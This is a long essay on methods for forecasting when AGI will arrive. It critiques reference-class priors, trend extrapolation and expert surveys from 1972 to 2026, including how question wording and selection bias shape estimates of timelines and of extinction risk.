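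Some readers rejected the whole approach. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, argued that a "first trial" at building AGI is not a clear event, can't be given a sensible probability and is no guide to later trials. The report partly answers this objection by treating trials as a convenient way to reach the distribution that matters, which is over the total time or effort that AGI will need. Whether research consists of separate attempts is then less important, but somebody still has to choose *X*.

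A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should fit other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. This could be tested. If *X* is 300, researchers should by now have achieved about one in five of the comparable goals they took up in 1956. It would be hard, though, to list those goals without being influenced by which ones were achieved.

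### Where extrapolation has worked

Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend depends on particular conditions and may stop when they change. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how much this matters when forecasting product costs. They collected yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to chemicals and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible starting year, they projected the average change of the previous five years forward by up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

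Their model assumes that the logarithm of a product's cost changes by a steady amount each year, plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If *K* is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has *m* past changes to learn from, the expected squared error after *τ* years is

*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term reflects future shocks, and the *τ*²/*m* term reflects the error in estimating the trend from limited data. With an adjustment for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, the model fit the actual errors well.

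The cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, with a *K* of 0.24. By this formula, a forecaster with 20 years of data would predict a fall of about 150-fold over the next ten years, and would typically be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. Over 20 years, the predicted fall is about 22,000-fold and the typical error is a factor of five. These errors are large, but small compared with the predicted change. Expert opinion has sometimes done worse. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

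So trends in this sample do break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. The sample favours that conclusion, however, because it leaves out 13 products with no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The method also assumes that all the products follow the same kind of random process. This assumption is a choice of reference class, but unlike Davidson's classes, it has been tested on thousands of past forecasts. Costs that fell faster also fluctuated more, so AI's unusually steep trends may be less reliable than most.

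*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this kind of forecast, which ties a product's cost to time, with Wright's law, which ties it to the total quantity produced. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them gives little extra reason to trust either.

Farmer and Lafond could also estimate the chance that solar panels would undercut another source of electricity by a given date, because both prices are measurable. AGI forecasters can measure the trend in computing power, but they don't know what level AGI requires. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, AGI is five years away if it needs a thousand times more than today, and fifteen if it needs a billion times more. If growth slows to 50% a year, reaching those levels would take 17 and 51 years. If AGI needs a new idea,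 computing power alone may never be enough. Better data on computing power would narrow the uncertainty about growth, but not about how much AGI needs.

### The exponent that should have been 2

When no one has measured what is required, forecasters often rely on what specialists believe. A recent result in mathematics shows that even a common belief among specialists can have little support.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) by the obvious method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n* to the power 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In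 October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it proved that no method can do better.

Aaronson had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. He was sceptical because nobody had a good argument for 2, though he had no good argument for a higher number either. Even so, the proof that the exponent is above 2 shocked him, because he had never expected this to be much easier to prove than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

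Bill Gasarch, another computer scientist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had thought the October result would be followed either by a faster method or by a long wait without one, which would suggest that 2.25 was the limit. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove that 2.25 was the limit.

Aaronson's account suggests that his colleagues' agreement was based on little evidence. But a single surprise can't show that mathematicians are overconfident in general, especially as people remember the conjectures that fail. Gasarch's experience is closer to what Popper had in mind, since the outcome wasn't on the list. A careful forecaster can leave some probability for "something else", but there is no obvious base rate for deciding how much.

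The date would have been hard to predict as well. By the end of 2025 the question had been open for 56 years, so Laplace's rule, with each year counted as one attempt, gave it less than a 2% chance of being answered in 2026. AI systems then began to search for proofs on a large scale. A forecaster who counted actual attempts instead of years would have given a higher probability, but would have needed to know how many attempts the AI systems would make and how good those attempts would be.

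### A distribution, a range or no number

Forecasters who accept that they know very little still disagree about how to express it. A common approach is to spread the probability widely over many years and revise it as evidence comes in, but ignorance alone doesn't determine how to spread it. A forecaster might claim to know only that AGI will arrive between 1 and 100 years from now. Spreading the probability evenly over those years gives a 9% chance that AGI arrives within ten years. Treating "1 to 10 years" and "10 to 100 years" as equally likely gives a 50% chance.

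Another answer is to give a range of probabilities, an approach known as imprecise probability. In the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 theory, the bottom of the range is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and the top is the least they would sell it for. At prices in between, they may decline to trade. This fits Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 observation that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this preference, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the second urn. Defenders of ranges think the preference is reasonable, and critics think it is a mistake.

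Ranges have practical drawbacks. With *X* anywhere from 100 to 1,000, Davidson's formula gives AGI a 2% to 11% chance of arriving within 20 years. A precaution that costs £1 million and prevents a £20 million loss is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%, so the range doesn't determine whether to buy it. The buyer needs a further rule, such as guarding against the worst case. A very wide range also changes slowly or not at all in response to new evidence. If *X* can be any number from 2 upwards, the range is 0% to 22%, and more years without AGI will lower the top but leave the bottom at 0%.

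Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts as defence planners use scenarios, preparing for those that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on how likely they are. They suggest signs that should prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks. They also want forecasts of how AGI arrival dates would change under different policies or levels of investment, the sort of conditional prediction that Popper allowed.

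A planner with a limited budget must prioritize some scenarios over others. If two scenarios would be equally harmful and cost the same to prepare for, a planner who funds only one is in effect judging it more likely. Because that judgment isn't written down as a probability, nobody can check it later.

Researchers who disagree about whether a breakthrough can be given a probability may still give the same answer in a survey that records only a single number. One may say 10% after averaging several models, another because it lies in the middle of a range from 1% to 20%, and a third only because the questionnaire required a number.

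## Early surveys of people working on AGI

Pollsters have asked AI specialists for such numbers since at least 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a questionnaire. The AI pioneer Donald Michie published the results the next year. According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by the forecast-collecting research project AI Impacts, it is unclear whether he also ran the poll. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) wrote that an objective basis for predicting the pace of progress would be preferable but "is lacking at present", and that for now people could only record samples of opinion.

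The respondents estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, take the results from Michie's graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely to be numbers of people. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observes that almost all later surveys gave shorter estimates, typically thirty to forty years. Because there were only five options, some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen fifty. Even so, computer scientists in 1972 don't seem to have been as wildly optimistic as they are popularly remembered.

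People working on AGI were already divided over its consequences. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, roughly half considered it negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few "overwhelming".

### Twenty-one people at AGI-09

By the 2000s most AI researchers worked on specific problems, such as recognising images. A small minority wanted to directly build general intelligence, which they called AGI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, one of this group's early conferences, held in Washington in March 2009. Seventeen of them did AI research, and six of the 21 were doctoral students.

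Baum and colleagues adapted their questions from formal elicitations, chiefly one that Granger Morgan and two others had carried out with climate scientists. Each participant gave a best guess for when AI would reach each of four milestones, and also the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that it would. One milestone was superhuman intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, list the median dates for the other three:

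| Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade school exam | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Doing Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. The participants may not all have had the same version of the test in mind. Some asked how long the conversation would last. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the interviewers encouraged them to think of an hour-long test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks.

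The participants agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed about the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine has to hide its superior abilities to pass as a person. Another pointed out that better language processing might be enough to pass the school exam without a child's intelligence. These disagreements matter more than a spread of dates would, because people with the same theory of intelligence could still disagree about how fast research will go but should mostly agree on which abilities are harder to build.

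The participants moved their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research. A typo reduced the sum to $1 billion for some of them, which makes the result less clear, but their comments show that many doubted more money would help. Several thought large grants would slow the field down by turning researchers into administrators, and many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine article on the survey, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) argue that these doubts were probably sincere, since the participants stood to gain from the funding. The doubts may still have been wrong, because much of AI's progress since then has depended on very expensive growth in computing power.

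The participants came closest to agreement on the method. Their options included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, a large hand-coded store of knowledge, and an "integrative design" that combines several methods. A strong majority favoured the integrative design, and no single method had strong support from more than a few people. But a supporter of neural networks and a supporter of logic can both vote for a combination, so the vote is weak evidence of a shared approach. The survey was also not anonymous, and Ben Goertzel, who helped run it, was a leading figure at the AGI conferences and was building an integrative system himself.

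Goertzel and colleagues wrote that opinions on risk "diverged wildly". The participants estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass a Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four put it above 60% whoever the developer was. Only four gave the same estimate for all three developers, and the others disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some mainly feared the AI itself, and others feared the people who would control it.

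AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, marked fifty years since the original workshop. Of 123 people who answered a poll there, 50 said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said they never would. Goertzel and colleagues thought their own later results broadly agreed with this poll, but the figures, which Müller and Bostrom subsequently obtained from the organisers, don't support that. The AI@50 question was more demanding than a Turing test, which explains some of the difference. The AI@50 respondents also mostly worked on other kinds of AI, and people who doubt that AGI is possible have little reason to attend an AGI conference.

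### The 2011 Winter Intelligence poll

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants at a conference on machine intelligence held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, six in philosophy, and the rest in other fields, including neuroscience, literature and business. Most respondents named a field other than AI, but they rated their knowledge of the subject highly. The poll asked when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, who would develop it, how closely it would resemble a human brain and what its consequences would be.

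Sandberg and Bostrom defined human-level machine intelligence as a system that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The respondents gave dates on the assumption that no global catastrophe would halt progress:

| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | Earliest answer | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Latest answer |
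|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 | 2028 | 2030 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 | 2150 | 2250 | 10,000 |

Two respondents thought such a machine would never exist, and three gave it an eventual chance of between 50% and 90%.

The median year for a 50% chance was 2050, but the earliest and latest answers were a thousand years apart, and the middle half spanned forty years. Most respondents were also very unsure of their own dates, since the median years for a 10% and a 90% chance were 122 years apart. Someone whose 50% date was 2040 might have considered 2080 quite possible, so part of the spread in answers reflects shared uncertainty rather than conflicting beliefs.

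Respondents also divided their probability among possible first developers, giving the most to industry, academia and the military or government. Sandberg and Bostrom found no statistically significant difference between these three. This doesn't show that respondents agreed, because the same result could arise if everyone gave all three equal probability or if the group were split into three camps, each confident in a different developer. With 35 people, a real preference for one developer could also go undetected. One participant doubted that the categories were separate, because military AI draws on industry and academia, and a state would presumably be quick to take over a breakthrough it considered strategically important.

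Respondents circled the route they considered most likely from three options. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose whole brain emulation, 12 a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 a completely artificial one. If the three routes were equally popular, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 60% of the time. Two respondents picked at random would agree on the route only about a third of the time, close to the minimum possible with three options.

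The answers about consequences clustered at "extremely good" and "extremely bad", and the form described the second as including existential catastrophe. When Sandberg and Bostrom checked individual answers, they found that many people put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the two peaks did not come from a split between optimists and pessimists. These people agreed that the stakes were high, but this gave them little help in deciding how likely either extreme was.

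Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents what milestone would lead them to expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. If the respondents had shared a model of progress, some of the same milestones should have come up repeatedly. About a third of the 24 recorded answers involved emulating an animal, but the animals ranged from a mouse to a monkey. Other answers included winning an Oxford-style debate, a toddler-level AGI, and an AI that could do AI research as well as a person. One respondent thought the milestone had already passed, and two didn't name one.

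Philosophers, AI specialists, other computer scientists and the remaining respondents did not differ significantly in their answers about who would develop AGI, what its consequences would be or which route would lead to it. If AI specialists had useful inside knowledge, one might expect their answers to stand out. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence against such knowledge, because groups of six or eight people are too small to reveal any but a very large difference.

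Respondents who gave later dates for a 10% chance tended to put more weight on neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8. This was one of three correlations, out of about 120, that remained significant after Sandberg and Bostrom corrected for the number of comparisons. A few extreme dates could still produce it in such a small sample.

Sandberg announced the results in a blog post, *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011). An online discussion of it, *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, quotes his remark that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". The median dates do look similar. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), nearly all surveys before 2016 that asked for a 50% date produced medians between 2035 and 2050. But many of these surveys drew on the same small community. Müller and Bostrom mention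 that the people at AGI-09 and those in the 2011 poll overlapped significantly, so the 2011 poll adds little evidence. Its respondents also disagreed about the route to AGI and the warning signs, and a shared model of AGI ought to cover both.

One reader in that discussion compared the respondents to the Montgolfier brothers, the balloon pioneers, being asked when people would land on the Moon. The reader wrote that they were experts on what had been done, "but not on what is required". None of the respondents knew what AGI would require, though the comparison is a little harsh on people who gave ranges of more than a century.

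### AGI researchers and the most-cited AI authors

Müller and Bostrom sent the same questions to several groups in 2012 and 2013 to compare AGI researchers with others in AI. One group was people at two linked AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and another was the hundred most-cited living AI authors they could identify. The questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which then meant AI that could match a typical person in most professions.

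| | AGI conference group | Most-cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 72 of 111 (65%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| Median date for a 10% chance of HLMI | 2022 | 2024 |
| Median date for a 50% chance | 2040 | 2050 |
| Median date for a 90% chance | 2065 | 2070 |
| Median chance of greatly superhuman AI within 2 years of HLMI | 15% | 5% |
| Median chance of it within 30 years of HLMI | 90% | 50% |
| Mean chance of an extremely good long-run impact | 28% | 20% |
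| Mean chance of an extremely bad one | 24% | 8% |
| Chose brain emulation among the most useful approaches | 46% | 0% |

The two groups differ least on dates. Their median dates for a 50% chance are ten years apart, and their mean dates, which a few very late answers raise, are almost identical at 2073 and 2072. But the AGI group gave three times as much probability to an existential catastrophe and was far more confident that superhuman AI would follow. In the AGI group, 46% considered brain emulation one of the most useful approaches, compared with none of the 29 cited authors who replied. With so few replies, the true share among cited authors could be as high as about 10%, but that is still far below 46%.

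Müller and Bostrom describe the disagreement over consequences as one between theoretical and technical groups. The other two groups they surveyed seem to fit this description. Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 18%, while members of the Greek association for AI put it at 6%. But most of the AGI conference group did technical work too. The two more worried groups had also attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise, and Bostrom was then writing a book on the dangers of superintelligence. People who came to these conferences may already have been more concerned about risk than their colleagues.

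The low response rate among the cited authors is another problem. About half of the 29 who replied, or about 15 of the hundred, gave a 50% date of 2050 or earlier. The share of the full hundred who held this view could be anywhere from about 15%, if all the others would have given a later date, to about 85%, if none would have. For the AGI group, whose median was 2040, the same calculation puts the share who would have given 2040 or earlier between about a third and two thirds.

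Some people didn't respond because they rejected the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether others felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the cited authors and the philosophy conference, and emailed them to press for a reply. Three replied. The two cited authors among them expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that sceptics had been less likely to respond. But the other 25 didn't answer, and they probably include those who reject the question most firmly.

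The published averages also leave out people who answered "never". Of the 170 respondents across the four groups, seven gave that answer for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Excluding them makes the average dates, especially those for a 90% chance, somewhat earlier than the respondents as a whole believed.

### People who expect success join the field

Selection bias can make a survey of an AGI conference unrepresentative even if everyone replies. Suppose that a large number of computer scientists are equally well informed, and that their dates for AGI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2090. If only those who expect AGI before 2050 decide to work on it, the median date among AGI researchers will be 2040, while the median for the whole group is 2060.

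In *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, AI Impacts tried to measure the effect using public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. The gap between AGI and other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic.

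These numbers come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. AI Impacts sorted them into groups quickly, and their statements span at least twelve years. Public predictions also tend to give earlier dates than survey answers. Müller and Bostrom asked both groups the same question within a few months and found a gap of ten years instead of eighteen.

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considers three explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own projects will take, as people commonly do. They may be close enough to the work to see that AGI is near. Or optimists may be more likely to enter the field, which Grace thinks must account for at least some of the gap. Others should pay more attention to the researchers' dates if the researchers know something special, but adjust the dates or give them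 less weight if the researchers are biased. Grace looked for signs of each explanation in the shape of the data, but all three would produce similar curves.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap between the groups' predicted dates as a rough upper limit on the bias. Expertise is unlikely to make AGI researchers' dates too late while selection makes them too early, so the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap. That limits it to about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and outsiders. Most of the error should be in the estimates of the smaller, more selected group, because the median of a large profession barely changes when a few optimists leave.

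This limit applies only to the difference between groups. If everyone in AI overestimates present methods or overlooks the same obstacle, comparing AGI researchers with other AI researchers won't reveal it. The limit also covers only dates, and other beliefs may affect who takes part. A conference on the dangers of AGI attracts people who think those dangers are serious, so a survey there may exaggerate how worried the field is.

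The effect also biases collections of forecasts. AI Impacts found that 80% of the surveys it had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers in particular. A combined median from such a collection would be too early, though the number of surveys might make it look more reliable. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed this kind of selection as a limitation of expert surveys.

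One possible remedy is to ask researchers about past progress, which they have observed, instead of the future. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten specialists how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%, and nearly all of the rest were lower. At 10% every twenty years, reaching human-level ability would take two centuries, much longer than AGI researchers were predicting. AI Impacts thinks this method should reduce the effects of selection and of optimism about one's own projects. But the specialists still had to decide what counted as a tenth of the way, and the calculation assumes a steady pace. A larger survey in 2016 included similar questions, and in a preliminary look at the answers, AI Impacts did not find similarly distant dates.

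## Large surveys and panels of AI researchers

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, each time contacting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Most of these people work on narrower problems than AGI, so the surveys are less affected by the selection bias of a poll at an AGI conference.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors, and 2,778 took part, or roughly 15%. Grace's *FAQ* (2025), which defends the method, explains that the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to reply. The organisers also paid respondents, typically $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

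A 15% response rate leaves even more room for error than the 29% that Müller and Bostrom got from the most-cited authors, so Grace and colleagues looked for indirect signs of bias. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average author, but they make up only about a tenth of the field, so this can't shift the totals much. People with an undergraduate degree from an Asian university also replied less often, and they tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so a fuller sample might have produced slightly earlier dates.

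Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The survey mostly records the views of people who know AI research well but have seldom considered this question.

### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents about HLMI, which in these surveys means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another 774 about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

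| | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey | 50% chance, 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI, but the 2023 forecast puts it 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Since the organisers assigned the questions at random, a difference between the two groups of respondents is very unlikely to explain the gap.

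Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would be a good reason for a later date if the questions had asked about adoption. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, but they would then have been answering a different question from the one in the published results.

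Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two other differences. One is that only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference seems too small to explain the gap. The averaged curves give full automation about a 20% chance by 2051, when HLMI already has slightly more than 50%. For disruption alone to explain this, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disruption serious enough to stop AI progress.

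The lead-up to the questions also differed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. In Tetlock's questions about Canada, detailed scenarios made a break-up seem more likely. Thinking of an especially difficult job may similarly have led respondents to give a later date for all jobs.

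### Asking for a year or a probability

The organisers also split respondents at random by the form of the question. Half named the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. These are the medians for HLMI:

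| Respondents who gave a year | | Respondents who gave a probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | Within 10 years | 10% |
| 50% chance | 20 years | Within 20 years | 30% |
| 90% chance | 50 years | Within 40 years | 50% |

Half of the sample thus reached even odds after 20 years and the other half after 40. The fitted curves give 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057, and the published 2047 combines the two. Neither question format is obviously better. People asked to name the year when the chance reaches 90% may assume there is one, while people who see "10 years" may just feel that this is too soon.

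An agreed model would largely prevent this. For example, a harbour office with a tidal model gives consistent answers whether a captain asks when the water will reach four metres or how deep it will be at noon.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same effect in a 2019 survey of authors from two of the conferences that Grace and colleagues used. Respondents asked to name years gave dates 57% closer to the present than those asked to give probabilities. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave dates 49% closer than those who took theirs in North America. But in a statistical model that included both personal characteristics and question form, only question form was a significant predictor.

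The 2023 survey also included a version of Robin Hanson's question about past progress, in which respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far less than Hanson's two centuries. The match with the HLMI date may be partly luck, because fields differ in pace and reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it on every task.

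### How the dates move

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey added four new venues, but researchers from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents, so the shift seems to reflect a real change of opinion.

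Respondents' dates for particular tasks moved much less. For 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the average date came forward by one year. Compared with 2016, 15 of the 18 repeated tasks had later dates, although HLMI had an earlier one. If people worked out their HLMI date from the tasks that lead up to it, these dates should tend to move together. They may have moved differently because ChatGPT was mainly news about how general AI systems could be, which matters more for HLMI than for laundry, but the survey doesn't include respondents' reasoning.

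Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2019. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would write a bestselling novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in 2016. Their date for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, compared with 2058 in 2016, even though the 2019 definition was much easier to meet. It required machines to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 definition required them to beat human workers at every task. Either researchers had become more pessimistic about human-level machine intelligence and more optimistic about novels, or the definition had little effect on their answers.

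To see how opinions change, Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They got 84 replies, 49 of which they could match to earlier answers, and they gave this group the original, stricter question. The group's combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift is not statistically significant. It also doesn't measure how consistent each person was, because individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the combined date.

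AI Impacts ran the next round in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. Its results page is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Extinction and the wording of the question

The 2023 respondents also estimated how likely AI is to end in disaster. Nearly all divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each then answered one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

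| What respondents estimated | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| If HLMI exists, its long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 47% |
| Such an outcome happens because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause such an outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

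Loss of control is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet the median estimate was 10% for extinction from loss of control and 5% for extinction from AI of any kind. The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did so was 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI of any kind, a difference that chance could explain.

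The question about HLMI's overall impact produced the lowest estimates, which is more puzzling. It assumes that HLMI exists and seems to include disasters short of extinction, so one would expect its estimates to be the highest. Perhaps respondents had less probability left for the worst outcome after filling in the other four. Even so, wording affected these answers much less than it affected the dates.

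Most respondents were also unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who expected bad outcomes, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Although the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

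Some critics suspect that people worried about extinction were more likely to take the survey. Grace replies that respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. This is a good answer, because those respondents probably didn't take part out of concern about the subject. But it also means that much of the support for the 5% comes from people who had hardly thought about the question before.

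People who aren't used to small probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues found an extreme case among college graduates. Some read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers make this mistake, since a person who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers.

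An open question gives a very different picture of researchers' concern. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) puts the share who named such a threat at 3%. Its title overstates this result, because a researcher who worries most about misinformation, because it is already happening, may still think there is a 10% chance of extinction. The response rate was only 4%, but even in a perfect sample, few researchers might name extinction as their main worry while many still considered it a substantial risk.

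### A panel that answers every month

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people and asks for their reasons as well as their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first full report, presents it as an attempt to map the whole range of expert opinion. The Institute also puts the questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

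In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a date of 2050 if it comes. The median superforecaster in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also gave 80%, with a date of 2047. The two groups agreed almost as closely on how important AI will be by 2040. On a scale that counts electricity as a technology of the century and agriculture as a technology of the millennium, experts put 35% of their probability on the century level and 24% on the millennium level, while superforecasters put 34% and 23%.

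People with such different backgrounds may make different mistakes, so their agreement should count for more than agreement among people at one AGI conference. But panelists can read the results of earlier surveys, which the Institute publishes. The agreement may also be limited to certain topics. In a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

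Because a majority of the panelists decides whether AGI exists, the Institute doesn't have to check every non-physical occupation itself, but panelists are partly forecasting each other's opinions. Someone who expects a suitable system in 2035 and thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2040. The panel's membership will probably change before then, and newer members may be harder or easier to convince. The majority could also be mistaken, and the question would then resolve in the wrong year.

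*Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch post, misreported the answers to an earlier question of this kind. The Institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say that reality was closest to each description. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, which the post reported as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

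An expert could answer 23% while giving rapid progress either almost no chance or a 23% chance. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to vote for rapid progress because they misjudge what happened or see it differently. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everybody will recognise it, and otherwise expect no votes for it.

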